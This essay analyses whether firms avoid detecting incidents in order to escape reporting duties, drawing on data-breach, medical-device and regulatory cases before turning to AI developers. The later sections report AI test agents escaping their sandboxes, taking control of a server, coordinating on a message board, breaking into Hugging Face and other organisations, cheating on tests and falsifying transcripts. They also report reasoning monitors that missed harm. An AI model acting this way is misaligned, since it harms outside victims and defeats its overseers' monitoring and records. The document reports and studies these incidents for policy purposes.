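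Apple is the clearest example here of a firm that could have searched and decided not to. In August 2021 it announced that it would compare customers' photos with fingerprints of known images. It paused the plan a month later, after privacy groups objected, and abandoned it in December 2022. In *West Virginia Attorney General Sues Apple*, the state Attorney General's Office calls the failure to use available technology "a choice". But nothing in this history suggests that Apple's motive was to avoid filing reports, and the privacy objections were real.

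Changes in the law provide better evidence than comparisons between companies. In December 2020, an EU privacy rule began to prohibit services from voluntarily scanning messages for abuse material. Reports about EU countries fell by about 58% until the EU passed an exemption, according to NCMEC's *Driving Advocacy with Data & Insights*. Abuse itself is very unlikely to have fallen by more than half, so the drop shows how strongly reports depend on searching. The exemption lapsed in April 2026, and the EU agreed in July to reinstate it.

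The REPORT Act, an American law passed in 2024, provides a more direct test of the effect of a reporting duty. It required services to report child sex trafficking and online enticement that they became aware of, but again did not require them to search. Reports of child sex trafficking rose from 8,480 in 2023 to 105,877 in 2025, according to NCMEC's *The Work Never Stops* (2026). This twelvefold increase makes it unlikely that the duty led services to search much less. It does not prove that they searched more, because they may have started to report cases they had previously found but not reported. The Act also raised the maximum fines for knowingly failing to report, which may explain part of the increase.

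A large number of reports does not prove good detection. Amazon's reports came from scanning AI training data. When people reviewed them, 99.6% were false positives and only 4,376 were confirmed, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley’s Big Tech Investigation Yields Child Safety Results*. OpenAI attributed a sharp rise in its own reports partly to having more capacity to review them, according to *OpenAI’s child exploitation reports increased sharply this year*. NCMEC found a more useful warning sign at Roblox, which reported far fewer cases of one violent form of exploitation than the public reported about its platform.

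The AI developer Amazon also kept little information about what it found. NCMEC told the Senate Judiciary Committee that an Amazon representative had described the company's systems as "intentionally designed not to collect or retain" information about the content or the user. The police could not act on any of the 1.1 million reports. Amazon may have had good reasons, since companies want to handle illegal images as little as possible and material copied from the public web may have no identifiable user. But Amazon started to include web addresses and file names after the committee began its inquiry, so it could have supplied more information earlier.

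### Medical devices and the date of awareness

*Late adverse event reporting from medical device manufacturers* (Everhart, Karaca-Mandic and colleagues, 2025) examined more than 4.4 million reports of deaths, injuries and malfunctions sent to the US Food and Drug Administration from September 2019 to December 2022 to see how often manufacturers met their 30-day deadline. It compared the date each manufacturer said it learned of the event with the date the agency received the report.

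| Time from awareness to report | Share of reports |
|---|---|
| Within 30 days | About 71% |
| 31 to 180 days | 4.5% |
| More than 180 days | 9.1% |
| Unknown, because a date was missing or invalid | About 15% |

More reports had unusable dates than were demonstrably late, but TechTarget's *Medical device report delays raise safety concerns* described nearly a third as late. Healthcare Purchasing News' *About One Third of Medical Device Adverse Events* (2025) quotes the study's more careful wording, that nearly a third were "not demonstrably submitted" on time.

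The 71% is uncertain too, because it relies on the manufacturers' own dates. A manufacturer can give too late a date without lying. Suppose a sales representative hears of an injury on 1 January, which starts the 30 days, but tells the complaints department only on 10 May. If the department enters 10 May as the date the manufacturer became aware and reports the injury on 1 June, the manufacturer appears to have reported in 22 days, and the data don't show the delay inside the company.

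However, manufacturers gave dates that made about 600,000 of their own reports late, most by more than five months. This is much better evidence of delay after awareness than the securities filings provide, because the firms supplied it against their own interests. It also suggests that many firms did not adjust their dates to look punctual. Three manufacturers and 13 devices accounted for 54.8% of the late reports, so the delays may reflect a few companies' backlogs more than a common strategy.

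The study cannot reveal injuries that manufacturers never heard about. An editorial quoted in BMJ Group's *Late adverse event reporting may prevent early detection of patient safety concerns* (2025) argues that regulators need to look for problems themselves in data from patients' routine care, instead of relying on reports. State reporting forms for AI incidents need not include a date of awareness, so officials may lack even the dates this study compared.

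## How regulators have treated late awareness

A firm gains less by staying ignorant if regulators punish it for failing to notice incidents as well as for reporting them late. In the six main cases below, somebody at the firm or one of its contractors had the important information before the firm reported it. Regulators have also fined firms that noticed nothing, but under laws that require adequate security rather than under reporting rules.

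| Firm | Problem began | First signal to staff or contractors | When the firm dated its awareness | Report or disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Presence Health | By 22 October 2013 | 22 October 2013 | 22 October 2013 | 31 January 2014 |
| Yahoo | December 2014 | Within days | 2016, after a new investigation | September 2016 |
| Uber | Late 2016 | November 2016 | No date; managers hid the theft | November 2017 |
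| Twitter | 4 November 2014 | 26 December 2018 | 7 January 2019 | 8 January 2019 |
| Booking.com | December 2018 | 8 or 9 January 2019 | 4 February 2019, when its investigation ended | 7 February 2019 |
| First American | 2014 | December 2018 or January 2019 | 24 May 2019, when a journalist called | 28 May 2019 |

### Firms that knew and reported late

Presence Health, a hospital group in Illinois, discovered on 22 October 2013 that paper operating-room schedules containing details of 836 patients were missing. HIPAA allowed at most 60 days for notification, until 21 December. According to the *Resolution Agreement*, Presence's settlement with the US health department (HHS), the group notified the department after 101 days, the patients after 104 and the media after 106. Presence blamed miscommunication among its staff.

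Presence agreed to pay $475,000 without admitting liability. HHS described this in January 2017 as its first settlement for late notice of a breach, more than seven years after the rule took effect. HIPAA would have let the department argue that a diligent hospital would have noticed sooner that the schedules were missing, but the department didn't need that argument because Presence was 41 days late even counting from its own discovery date. The case therefore doesn't show how strictly the department applies the constructive-knowledge part of the rule.

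Presence also had to rewrite its policies on how staff handle reports of possible breaches, train staff in them, and set sanctions for employees who ignored them. These measures help information move through a hospital, but they do not make anyone search harder for missing records. While investigating the late report, the department looked at smaller breaches from 2015 and 2016 that Presence had reported, and found that Presence had told several groups of patients late.

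Yahoo waited much longer to disclose a breach. Its security team learned within days of a December 2014 intrusion that Russian hackers had stolen usernames, email addresses, phone numbers and other data from hundreds of millions of accounts, which the team called the company's "crown jewels", according to the SEC (2018). Senior managers and company lawyers also heard about the theft, but Yahoo did not disclose it until September 2016, when it was selling its main business to Verizon. Until then, its public filings had mentioned breaches only as a risk, and it had not told Verizon about this one, as Shearman & Sterling's *SEC Issues $35 Million Fine For Alleged Failure To Disclose Data Breach* explains.

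The SEC's four-day rule did not yet exist, so the agency relied on general rules against misleading investors and on Yahoo's lack of procedures for deciding what to disclose. Yahoo's successor company, Altaba, paid $35 million. Yahoo's shares had already lost nearly $1.3 billion in value after Yahoo announced the breach, and Verizon had paid $350 million less for the business.

Uber's security chief, Joseph Sullivan, hid a 2016 breach in which hackers stole personal details of 57 million customers and 600,000 drivers, according to The Record's *Appellate court upholds sentence for former Uber cyber executive Joe Sullivan*. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) was investigating Uber's data security at the time. Sullivan treated the theft as a "bug bounty", a reward companies pay to researchers who report flaws, and had the hackers sign non-disclosure agreements, according to Courthouse News'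 *Ninth Circuit upholds conviction of ex-Uber security chief in data breach cover-up* (2025). New managers disclosed the breach in November 2017. In 2018 Uber paid $148 million to settle claims by every American state that it had broken their data-security and breach-notification laws.

In October 2022 a jury convicted Sullivan of obstructing the FTC's investigation and of misprision (concealing someone else's felony). The sentence was three years' probation and a $50,000 fine, according to Business Law Today (2025). A federal appeals court upheld the conviction in March 2025 in *USA v. Sullivan* (McKeown, 2025), then amended the opinion that November and refused to rehear the case. In March 2026, Sullivan asked the Supreme Court to consider whether the jury should have had to find a link between his conduct and the FTC's proceeding.

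Neither offence is a breach of a reporting deadline. Misprision requires the accused to know of the felony, so a security chief who had never learned of the theft could not have committed misprision.

### Knowledge that stayed with staff or contractors

The Irish regulator's Twitter decision comes closest to punishing a firm for what it should have known. From November 2014, a software fault made some users' private tweets public if they changed their email address on an Android phone. The Data Protection Commission's *In the matter of Twitter International Company* (2020) sets out what happened after an outside researcher reported the fault through Twitter's bug bounty programme:

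- 26 December 2018: the report reached a contractor that assessed such reports for Twitter Inc., the American parent company.
- 29 December: the contractor passed it on, rating it low risk.
- 2 January 2019: Twitter Inc.'s security staff read it after the holidays.
- 3 January: the parent's lawyers decided that it might be a breach of personal data.
- 4 January: staff opened an incident file but forgot to add the data protection officer, because they assumed that involving a lawyer had covered that step.
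- 7 January: the officer heard about the breach at a weekly meeting.
- 8 January: Twitter reported it.

Twitter International Company, the Irish subsidiary responsible for European users' data, had the duty to report. Its American parent was legally its contractor. Twitter argued that the report was on time because the 72 hours began when the parent told the subsidiary's data protection officer on 7 January. EDPB guidance seemed to support this, since under it a client in principle becomes aware of a breach only when its contractor tells it.

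Helen Dixon, then Ireland's data protection commissioner, accepted that as the normal rule but made an exception. If the procedure a client has agreed with its contractor fails, or the contractor does not follow it, the client has "constructive awareness" through the contractor. Dixon reasoned that the duty to report would otherwise depend on the contractor doing its job properly. Twitter should have known by 3 January at the latest, so its report, due on 6 January, was two days late.

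The decision is narrower than the word "constructive" suggests. Lawyers at the parent company had actually identified a possible breach on 3 January, and Dixon attributed their knowledge to the subsidiary, which is closer to imputed knowledge. Dixon also rejected the holidays as an excuse for leaving the contractor's message unread until 2 January, but did not start the 72 hours earlier because of that delay. Dixon did not find that Twitter should have discovered the fault before the researcher did, although the fault was more than four years old.

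Dixon wrote that the 72-hour limit assumes a company has systems that make it aware of breaches promptly. A later regulator might use this reasoning against a company with no monitoring. But when Twitter objected that the inquiry had strayed into its security measures, Dixon replied that the decision made no findings about them.

Twitter's poor records were a separate violation. The GDPR requires a company to document each breach well enough for the regulator to check whether it reported properly. Twitter's main incident report left out why the subsidiary had heard late and how the company had assessed the risk to users. The regulator's investigator had concluded from the records that nobody could establish whether Twitter met the deadline. Reconstructing the dates took several rounds of questions, and Twitter changed its account of the contractor's assessment, first saying it had departed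 from the agreed process and then that it had been on time. The duty to document breaches makes it riskier for a company to avoid writing down what it learned and when.

In December 2018, criminals telephoned 40 hotels in the United Arab Emirates and tricked staff into revealing their passwords for Booking.com, the Dutch travel website. They gained access to the data of 4,109 guests, including the credit card details of 283, according to the EDPB's *Dutch SA fines Booking.com for delay in reporting data breach*. A hotel then warned a Booking.com employee by email that a stranger had asked a guest for card details. WSGR Data Advisor (2021) dates this email to 9 January 2019, and Mayer Brown's *Booking.com fined by Dutch data protection authority for delays in reporting data* (2021) to 8 January.

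The same hotel reported a second guest's complaint by email on 13 January. The strangers knew exact details of both reservations, the hotel manager suspected a breach of Booking.com's system, and the email's subject line included "leaked guest information". The Dutch regulator counted the 72 hours from this second email, which suggests that it did not consider one complaint enough. The report was due on 16 January, but Booking.com sent it on 7 February, 22 days late.

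Booking.com argued that it could not have told the regulator anything useful before its internal investigation ended on 4 February. The regulator answered that the GDPR lets companies report in stages, and that Booking.com had deliberately chosen to investigate thoroughly first. It also did not accept as an excuse that the hotel had emailed instead of using the official reporting channel, or that the employee who received the email had not sent it straight to the security team. A company must look into every possible sign of a breach, however it arrives. The regulator fined Booking.com €475,000, having taken off €50,000 for steps such as warning customers and offering compensation.

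The Dutch regulator later monitored Booking.com more closely, and according to Privacy-Web, the company now reports breaches on time. The monitoring came after the fine, so their effects are hard to separate.

First American, a large US title insurer, had a similar problem within its management. From 2014, anyone with a link to one of its documents could see other people's by changing digits in the web address. According to the SEC (2021), the fault exposed more than 800 million images, some showing social security numbers and financial information. An internal test revealed the fault around the end of 2018.

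According to Sullivan & Cromwell's *SEC Charges Issuer for Inadequate Cybersecurity Disclosure Controls* (2021), security staff finished a report on 11 January 2019 and rated the fault a medium risk, which gave the company 45 days to repair it. Somebody then recorded it as low risk, which extended the limit to 90 days, and staff missed that limit too. On 24 May a journalist told the company about the fault. The chief security officer and the chief information officer then learned of the January report, but in several meetings over the next four days they did not mention it to the executives preparing the company's public statement.

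The SEC's case against First American relied on a rule that listed companies must have procedures for getting relevant information to the people who decide what to disclose. This approach avoids the question of whose knowledge counts as the company's, because the violation is the lack of a working procedure. First American paid $487,616, and the SEC did not accuse it of missing a reporting deadline.

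The SolarWinds case shows how hard that approach can be to defend in court. Russian hackers had used the company's software to enter government and corporate networks, and the SEC sued SolarWinds and its security chief in October 2023. One of its claims was that staff had misclassified two security incidents, so executives never considered whether to disclose them. In July 2024 a federal judge dismissed this claim and most of the others, reasoning that isolated mistakes do not prove a company's procedures are inadequate. The SEC dropped the rest of the case in November 2025. No court tested the SEC's reasoning in First American, because that company settled. A company that made the same clerical error today would have a stronger defence.

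### Incidents that nobody at the firm noticed

No regulator in the six main cases used a reporting rule to punish a firm for the time before the first signal. Twitter's fault had existed for more than four years when the first signal came. Some European regulators thought the Irish inquiry should also have considered Twitter's security duties. The EDPB could not establish a violation from the facts in the file, according to the Data Protection Commission's *Decision exercising corrective powers made under the Data Protection Act 2018* (2020). This was partly because the inquiry covered how Twitter reported the breach and not the breach itself.

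Twitter's limited records also made a full count of the harm impossible. It identified 88,726 affected users in Europe, but its logs went back only to September 2017, so it could not identify those affected in the first three years.

The SEC penalized Yahoo over a 2014 data theft that the company had known about. It did not penalize Yahoo over a larger theft in 2013, in which hackers took data from all 3 billion Yahoo accounts. Yahoo discovered the 2013 theft only in late 2016, after police showed it some of the stolen data.

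When regulators do punish a company for failing to notice a breach, they mostly rely on its duty to keep data secure. The clearest example is British Airways. An attacker entered its systems on 22 June 2018 and stole customers' payment details until an outsider alerted the airline 75 days later, on 5 September. British Airways told the ICO, the UK regulator, the next day, well within the 72-hour deadline. In October 2020 the ICO fined it £20 million for poor security and criticised it for not detecting the attack itself.

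The ICO fined the hotel group Marriott £18.4 million in the same month. Attackers had entered the systems of the Starwood hotel chain in 2014, before Marriott bought it, and Marriott discovered them in September 2018. This fine was also for inadequate security, and it covered only the months after the GDPR took effect.

New York's financial regulator also used a security rule against First American. It fined the company $1 million in November 2023 for lacking an effective cybersecurity policy and failing to correct the fault, according to Orrick's *NYDFS settles with title insurance company for $1 million* (2023). First American failed to act on a known weakness, but a security duty also covers failing to find one.

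In 2025, Britain's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) fined two companies that had received warnings of a breach but handled them badly. In August 2023, the genetic testing company 23andMe received a claim that someone had stolen its customers' data, but dismissed it as a hoax. It began a full investigation only in October, when an employee found the data for sale online. At the outsourcing company Capita, an automatic alert flagged an intruder within 10 minutes, but staff took 58 hours to isolate the infected computer. The fines, £2.31 million for 23andMe and £14 million for Capita, were for failing to keep personal data secure, so the ICO could punish slow reactions without having to prove when either company became "aware" of a breach.

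### Which failures are common

Poor internal communication played a part in four of the six main cases. Staff at Presence misunderstood one another, staff at Twitter forgot to add a colleague to a file, an employee at Booking.com did not forward an email, and security staff at First American did not inform the executives. Uber is the only case with clear proof that a senior manager set out to hide an incident. Lawyers and managers at Yahoo may have misjudged what they had to disclose.

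These proportions may not hold for breaches in general. Regulators rarely hear of an incident that nobody noticed. They also choose cases they can prove, and it is easier to prove what was in an email than what a better monitor would have caught.

Regulators rarely punish lateness alone. Mishcon de Reya analysed breach reports to the ICO and found that about 12,000 were late, but the ICO issues only a handful of data-protection fines a year for violations of every kind.

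### Penalties and the size of the firms

| Firm | Main reason for the penalty | Penalty | Compared with annual revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Booking.com | Late report | €475,000 | 0.004% (parent company) |
| Twitter | Late report and poor records | $500,000 | 0.014% |
| First American | Information not reaching executives; poor security | $1.49 million from two regulators | 0.02% |
| Marriott | Poor security | £18.4 million | 0.1% |
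| British Airways | Poor security | £20 million | 0.2% |
| Capita | Poor security | £14 million | 0.6% |
| Yahoo | Misleading investors | $35 million | 0.8% of the price of its main business |
| Uber | Hiding a theft; poor security | $148 million | 1.3% |

The fines for late reports are tiny for companies of this size. Twitter was fined $500,000, which it took in about every hour and a quarter. The legal maximum was $69.2 million, or 2% of its parent's revenue. Dixon's draft decision, sent to other European regulators in May 2020, proposed a fine of between $150,000 and $300,000, and she raised it only after the EDPB ordered an increase.

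The table omits Presence because comparing it with other HIPAA cases is more useful. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Time Waits for No One* (2017) notes that Presence's $475,000 settlement was well below the 2016 average of about $2 million, although Presence was a relatively large health system. But at $568 per affected patient, the settlement was not small relative to the breach.

The security fines were much larger, but the breaches were usually worse. British Airways lost the data of more than 400,000 people, including many payment card numbers, whereas Twitter had no evidence that anyone had misused the exposed tweets. Part of the gap between the two fines therefore reflects harm rather than a policy of punishing ignorance more severely than delay. Concealment cost Uber the most relative to its revenue, and Yahoo lost 10 times as much from the lower sale price as from the SEC's penalty.

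### What a firm would learn about how hard to look

A company that already receives warnings gains little in Europe from delaying action on them. The 72-hour reporting period can start when a junior employee receives an email or when a contractor's lawyers make a decision, so the company is better off making sure warnings reach the people who file reports. This also costs much less than new monitoring.

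However, the cases also give companies a reason not to seek warnings in the first place. Twitter learned of its fault because it ran a bug bounty programme. Without the programme, it might have gone on exposing users' tweets, but it would not have missed the reporting deadline by two days. A $500,000 fine is too small to make a large company close a useful programme, but it does nothing to encourage companies to run one.

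The security fines give firms a reason to look for breaches only if finding one lowers the fine enough. The arithmetic is the same as for the EPA's discount on environmental penalties. If outsiders have a 20% chance of discovering a breach, a company that finds it and has to report it comes out ahead only if the regulator cuts the fine by more than 80%, even before counting the cost of the search. The ICO reduced British Airways' fine by 20% for the airline's conduct after it learned of the attack, then cut it further because of the pandemic. Finding a breach early can also lower the fine by limiting the damage, but this helps less when the harm happens all at once.

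American AI developers, by contrast, risk more under the state AI laws by finding an incident and reporting it late than by never finding it, unless they break a promise in their own published safety frameworks. New York can fine a developer up to $1 million for a first violation, which is more than any of the penalties above for lateness alone. The state laws impose no general duty to detect incidents, so they lack that basis for a fine like British Airways'.

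Individuals face a similar imbalance. Sullivan's conviction gives security chiefs a strong reason not to hide what they know, and the First American case gives companies a reason to keep their executives informed. But the SEC charged the company, not the executives whom nobody had told, so a manager worried mainly about personal liability may still prefer not to ask.

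## What AI developers can leave undetected

Most of the evidence on whether firms avoid finding problems is about hacked databases, faulty medical devices, factory pollution and illegal images. It may not apply well to AI, because a developer holds nearly all the records of what its models do, and outsiders may not recognise a model's actions. In 2026, AI developers failed to notice serious incidents for weeks or months. They also searched for incidents that nobody else had noticed and published them, although the law probably did not require it.

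### Choices that determine what a developer knows

A developer makes at least five choices that affect whether it finds an incident. The examples below come from reports that OpenAI and Anthropic published in the summer of 2026.

| Choice | Example from 2026 |
|---|---|
| Which records to keep | Anthropic had kept old test transcripts, so in August it could find an incident from January |
| Which records to review | Anthropic first searched its cybersecurity tests for unintended internet access in late July |
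| Which tests to run | Anthropic had never tested a model in a hacking exercise that looked partly real and had no permitted solution |
| Which internal uses to monitor | OpenAI's checks on models' written reasoning focused on coding by its staff, not on research |
| Who may declare an incident or stop a test | OpenAI's on-call staff investigated an alert in June and advised that the test could continue |

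A count of incidents is a poor measure of a developer's diligence. OpenAI and Anthropic test how well their models can hack, with the usual safeguards switched off, to learn what a model can do before they release it. All the break-ins described here happened during such tests. A developer that skipped these tests would have had fewer incidents in 2026 and would have known less about its models.

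Outsiders knew little about these choices beforehand. When the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, compared developers in late 2025, it found no published framework for reporting serious incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI. OpenAI told the institute it had formal response plans, escalation thresholds and on-call staff. An early 2026 risk report from Anthropic listed several kinds of monitoring for internal use, including automatic checks on its coding agent and on proposed changes to its code.

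### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026 OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of how well models can exploit software flaws. The agents were supposed to have no internet access, but they reached the internet through an internal server that supplied them with software packages. They then broke into Hugging Face while looking for ways to cheat on the test.

According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), Hugging Face detected the intrusion through its own AI-assisted monitoring, which connected several warning signs, and reported the attack to law enforcement. The company could tell that AI agents were responsible, but not whose model they used.

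OpenAI's technical report of 26 August gives this sequence:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Around 26 May | Agents reach the internet through the package server; an internal team sees an agent exchanging messages with others and instances of forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | A security alert leads responders to the agents' message board; on-call staff advise that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | After the server fails, responders find that agents had taken administrator control of it, and take it offline |
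| 7 July | Cybersecurity tests resume |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack |
| 17 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether its own data is affected |
| 19 July | An alert about OpenAI's own systems leads staff to start shutting down the test |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds evidence linking its agents to the attack and tells Hugging Face |
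| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its agents' role |

Accounts of who discovered OpenAI's involvement differ. In its first statement, OpenAI (2026) wrote that its security team had discovered the activity internally. ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* relays a Reuters report that OpenAI was unaware until Hugging Face published its post. The August timeline partly supports both. OpenAI's own monitoring raised the alert on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face's post, but for a separate attack by agents on OpenAI's systems. Responders then found Hugging Face credentials in files the agents had left elsewhere, and Hugging Face confirmed that its attacker had taken some of those credentials.

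Alerts on 5 and 19 July led OpenAI to act, and both came from trouble on its own systems. OpenAI describes no alert from the three days when its agents were inside Hugging Face's systems. This fits both the view that firms have good reason to look for harm to themselves and the objection that they have less reason to look for harm to others.

OpenAI now also monitors its models' reasoning during tests and training. It estimates that its current system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. OpenAI made this estimate after it knew what to look for, so the estimate is weak evidence of what a careful developer would have caught in July. But it does suggest that detection was limited by where OpenAI used monitoring, since the technique already existed.

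### When OpenAI became aware

The date of the earliest known warning moved back as OpenAI published more. After executives described the incident at a conference in early August, Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had discovered the agents' messages in early July. Three weeks later, the technical report disclosed two earlier warnings, the alert of 27 June and the internal team's observation around 26 May. OpenAI acknowledges that, with hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. It also reports that on 5 and 6 July the leaders in charge of incident response did not realise that the message board existed or how much it mattered, although on-call responders had found it in June.

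If a law had treated the agents' conduct as reportable from the start, the date of the report would have depended on whose knowledge counted and what they had to know.

| What starts the clock | 72-hour deadline | 15-day deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Internal team's observation, about 26 May | 29 May | 10 June |
| Responders' findings, 27 June | 30 June | 12 July |
| Administrator-level compromise, 5 July | 8 July | 20 July |
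| Alert on OpenAI's systems, 19 July | 22 July | 3 August |
| Link to Hugging Face, 20 July | 23 July | 4 August |

The break-in had not happened by the first three dates, so they could only have started a reporting clock for the agents' earlier escapes. Those escapes were more useful to report than the break-in. A report due within 72 hours of the June alert would have reached officials 11 days before the break-in began, while a 15-day deadline would have expired in the middle of it. The short deadline loses this advantage when a firm learns of an incident only after the damage is over.

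*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports what three outside researchers found in six days at OpenAI for the nonprofit METR. They examined the agents' behaviour, but not when OpenAI knew of it. They found that about 1,200 agents had used the message board and about 700 had joined the attack. OpenAI set the dates they could investigate, 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the transcripts they read were from 7 July or later. OpenAI's own investigation was outside their remit, and they did not check the claims in its technical report. We therefore have only OpenAI's word for the dates in the table above, although several of them reflect badly on the company.

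The investigation also found that the agents looked for ways to falsify their own transcripts, because they wrongly believed that the test's automatic scorer would read them. This problem is rare with medical devices or pollution, where the source of the harm does not edit the records. Wijk and colleagues found small falsified passages in about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated. OpenAI reports that none of the attempts it saw altered the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately use. If agents learned to alter those logs too, a developer could keep and read every record without learning what had happened.

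### Incidents that Anthropic found by searching

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to check its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review that began on 23 July and covered 141,006 test runs. By the next day, the company had found three incidents in which its Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems. The models had been told they had no internet access, but Anthropic and an outside testing company had mistakenly left it available.

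In August, while collecting transcripts for METR to review, Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January, in a set of transcripts that its first search had left out. It then searched about 481 million transcripts. An automatic first pass selected 9.2 million for Claude to examine, and Claude found no further incident as serious as the four.

Two more cases became public in other ways. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported on 4 August that Claude Mythos 5 had gone beyond its instructions during a hacking test. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), this behaviour occurred in nine of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations. In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal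 use* (2026) described less serious behaviour, such as working around access restrictions and submitting a sensitive form on a real website. Some of the websites involved belonged to American government agencies. Anthropic told each agency and briefed the White House.

One of those agencies was the Philadelphia police, whose website for unsolved murders had received a false tip from a Claude model.

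| Incident | Happened | Found | Found by | Affected organisations told | Made public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three break-ins during tests | Earliest in April | 24 July | Anthropic's review of old transcripts | 27 July | 30 July |
| Fourth break-in | January | August | Anthropic, while collecting transcripts for METR | By 9 September | 9 September |
| Actions in the UK government's test | By 4 August | By 4 August | The outside tester | Not stated | 4 August |
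| False tip to Philadelphia police | 18 July | More than two months later | Anthropic | 7 October | 9 October |

Anthropic took at least six months to find the January incident and about three to four months to find the earliest of the other three. It then contacted the three organisations within three days. A deadline that starts at awareness would have changed little, because most of the delay came before detection.

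The same is probably true of the false tip, which drew the angriest response. Police complained that Anthropic did not inform them for months (Landymore, 2026, *Police Furious After an Anthropic AI Model Submitted a Bogus Tip*). The tip arrived on 18 July, and Anthropic notified the department 81 days later, on 7 October (CBS News, 2026, *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI*). Mitchell (2026, *Anthropic AI Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip*) cites a report that the company discovered the tip only after more than two months. If so, detection took up at least three quarters of the delay, and Anthropic notified the police within about 19 days of discovering the tip.

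If Anthropic had kept its records for only 90 days, as many companies do, its July search could not have covered anything before 25 April. By August, all records of the January incident would have been gone without anyone having to decide to hide it.

Anthropic also changed its view of the incidents. In July it considered them closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models, largely because the models had written that they believed the targets were simulated. By September, after rerunning parts of the transcripts with altered evidence, it concluded that the models had behaved recklessly and had interpreted evidence in ways that favoured continuing. Anthropic wrote that it should not have made such strong claims based on what the models wrote about their beliefs. A developer that had stopped investigating after the first week would have honestly classified the incidents as less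 serious.

Monitoring can fail for similar reasons. Anthropic tested a new monitor that reads models' reasoning after the fact and found that it would have missed the worst of the three incidents first reported. The model's reasoning led the monitor to conclude that the environment was simulated, so the monitor detected no real harm. Another new system, which blocks actions as they happen, reliably caught this behaviour.

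### What outsiders noticed

Data theft often comes to light because thieves sell the data, demand a ransom or use stolen card numbers. An AI agent that breaks into a system during a test does none of these things, so the victim has to notice the intrusion without these signs.

Of the four organisations whose experience is known, only Hugging Face noticed the incident. The two companies that Anthropic managed to reach in July had not noticed, and neither had the Philadelphia police, because a spam filter caught the false tip before it reached detectives (Police1, *AI model submits false tip on Philadelphia Police unsolved homicide case*, 2026). One in four is well below the 64% chance that would give the firm in the running example enough reason to look. But four cases cannot establish the true chance, which could be lower still if developers and victims both missed other incidents.

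Outsiders may also notice an incident without tracing it to a developer. One of Anthropic's models uploaded a malicious software package to PyPI, a public library of Python software. The library's automatic defences removed it after about an hour, but nobody at PyPI traced it to Anthropic. In another incident, Hugging Face's investigation had turned up the name of an OpenAI server, and Hugging Face might eventually have identified the company without help.

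Outside testers are much better able than victims to detect incidents because they hold the transcripts. A developer cannot leave an incident undiscovered if a government institute is reading the same records and intends to publish. But testers see only the tests they run, so they would not have seen OpenAI's agents exchanging messages on an internal server.

### Whether the law required a report

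Arnold and Llerena concluded in July that the Hugging Face break-in was arguably not reportable under any of the three state laws. California's was the only one in force, but all three define a critical safety incident in the same way. The break-in caused no harm of the kind that three of the four categories require, which left only the category for models that deceive their developers. It has three elements, all of which an incident must meet:

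- **Deception to get round the developer's controls or monitoring.** The agents bypassed OpenAI's restrictions to cheat on its test, which might count. But they might also have simply used every available means to solve the task, and in July the public did not know whether they had tried to hide what they did.
- **Outside a test designed to produce that behaviour.** Arnold and Llerena think the break-in arguably met this condition. OpenAI designed the test to measure hacking skill in a closed environment, not to provoke an attack on a real company.
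- **Materially increased catastrophic risk.** They consider this the hardest to satisfy. The financial damage was limited, nobody was injured, and most improvements in a model's abilities also raise the potential consequences of its actions.

The findings published in August strengthen the case for reporting. The agents tried to disguise what they had done, although OpenAI found little sign that they were trying to fool human reviewers as well as the automatic grader. A developer could still argue that a test's grader is neither a control nor monitoring. On the third element, OpenAI's first statement called the break-in "an unprecedented cyber incident", and California's definition of catastrophic risk mentions cyberattacks that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight. A court would still have to connect the episode to a danger on the scale of 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage.

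The evidence of deception came from studying the transcripts. If OpenAI discovered a reportable incident when it linked its agents to the break-in on 20 July, California's deadline for reporting it was 4 August. METR's team first arrived on 29 July and received its fullest set of transcripts in mid-August. Because the definition is so narrow, avoiding the follow-up investigation could help a developer more than avoiding the initial discovery.

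Anthropic's four break-ins fit the definition even less well. Nobody was hurt, and Anthropic found that its models never tried to conceal evidence of their actions. The false tip caused no injury either. So the narrow definition probably mattered more than the deadline in all of these cases, since an incident outside the definition has no deadline. The FRONTIER Act, which would count loss of control without an injury, might have covered the Hugging Face break-in. The EU's Code of Practice might have applied as well, because its deadline for serious cybersecurity breaches does not require an injury.

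### Lawsuits, inquiries and official figures

California sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that the Hugging Face attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*, 2026). The allegation concerns prevention, but detection may still matter, because what OpenAI's staff saw in May and June is evidence of what the company could have foreseen in July. If the state uses it that way, other developers may conclude that noticing early signs is a legal risk unless they also act on them.

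The Federal Trade Commission is also investigating AI companies under its general power over unfair or deceptive practices, as Axios reported in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026). That power does not depend on a reporting deadline. A company that promised the public more monitoring than it carried out could face a deception claim even if it never learned of an incident.

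Outsiders cannot easily check whether developers have reported any of these incidents to California, because SB 53 exempts incident reports from the state's public-records law. Starting in January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must produce an annual summary that anonymises and combines companies' reports. The summary may give a first idea of how many reports developers file, but a low number could mean few incidents, a narrow definition of an incident, or little effort to find them.

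### Evidence for and against strategic ignorance

Several facts are consistent with developers preferring not to know. OpenAI left its research outside its main system for monitoring models' reasoning, and resumed cybersecurity tests two days after finding that agents had taken control of an internal server. Anthropic had records of its January incident for months without reading them closely, and it accepts that it and its testing partner could have reviewed transcripts and network logs more thoroughly.

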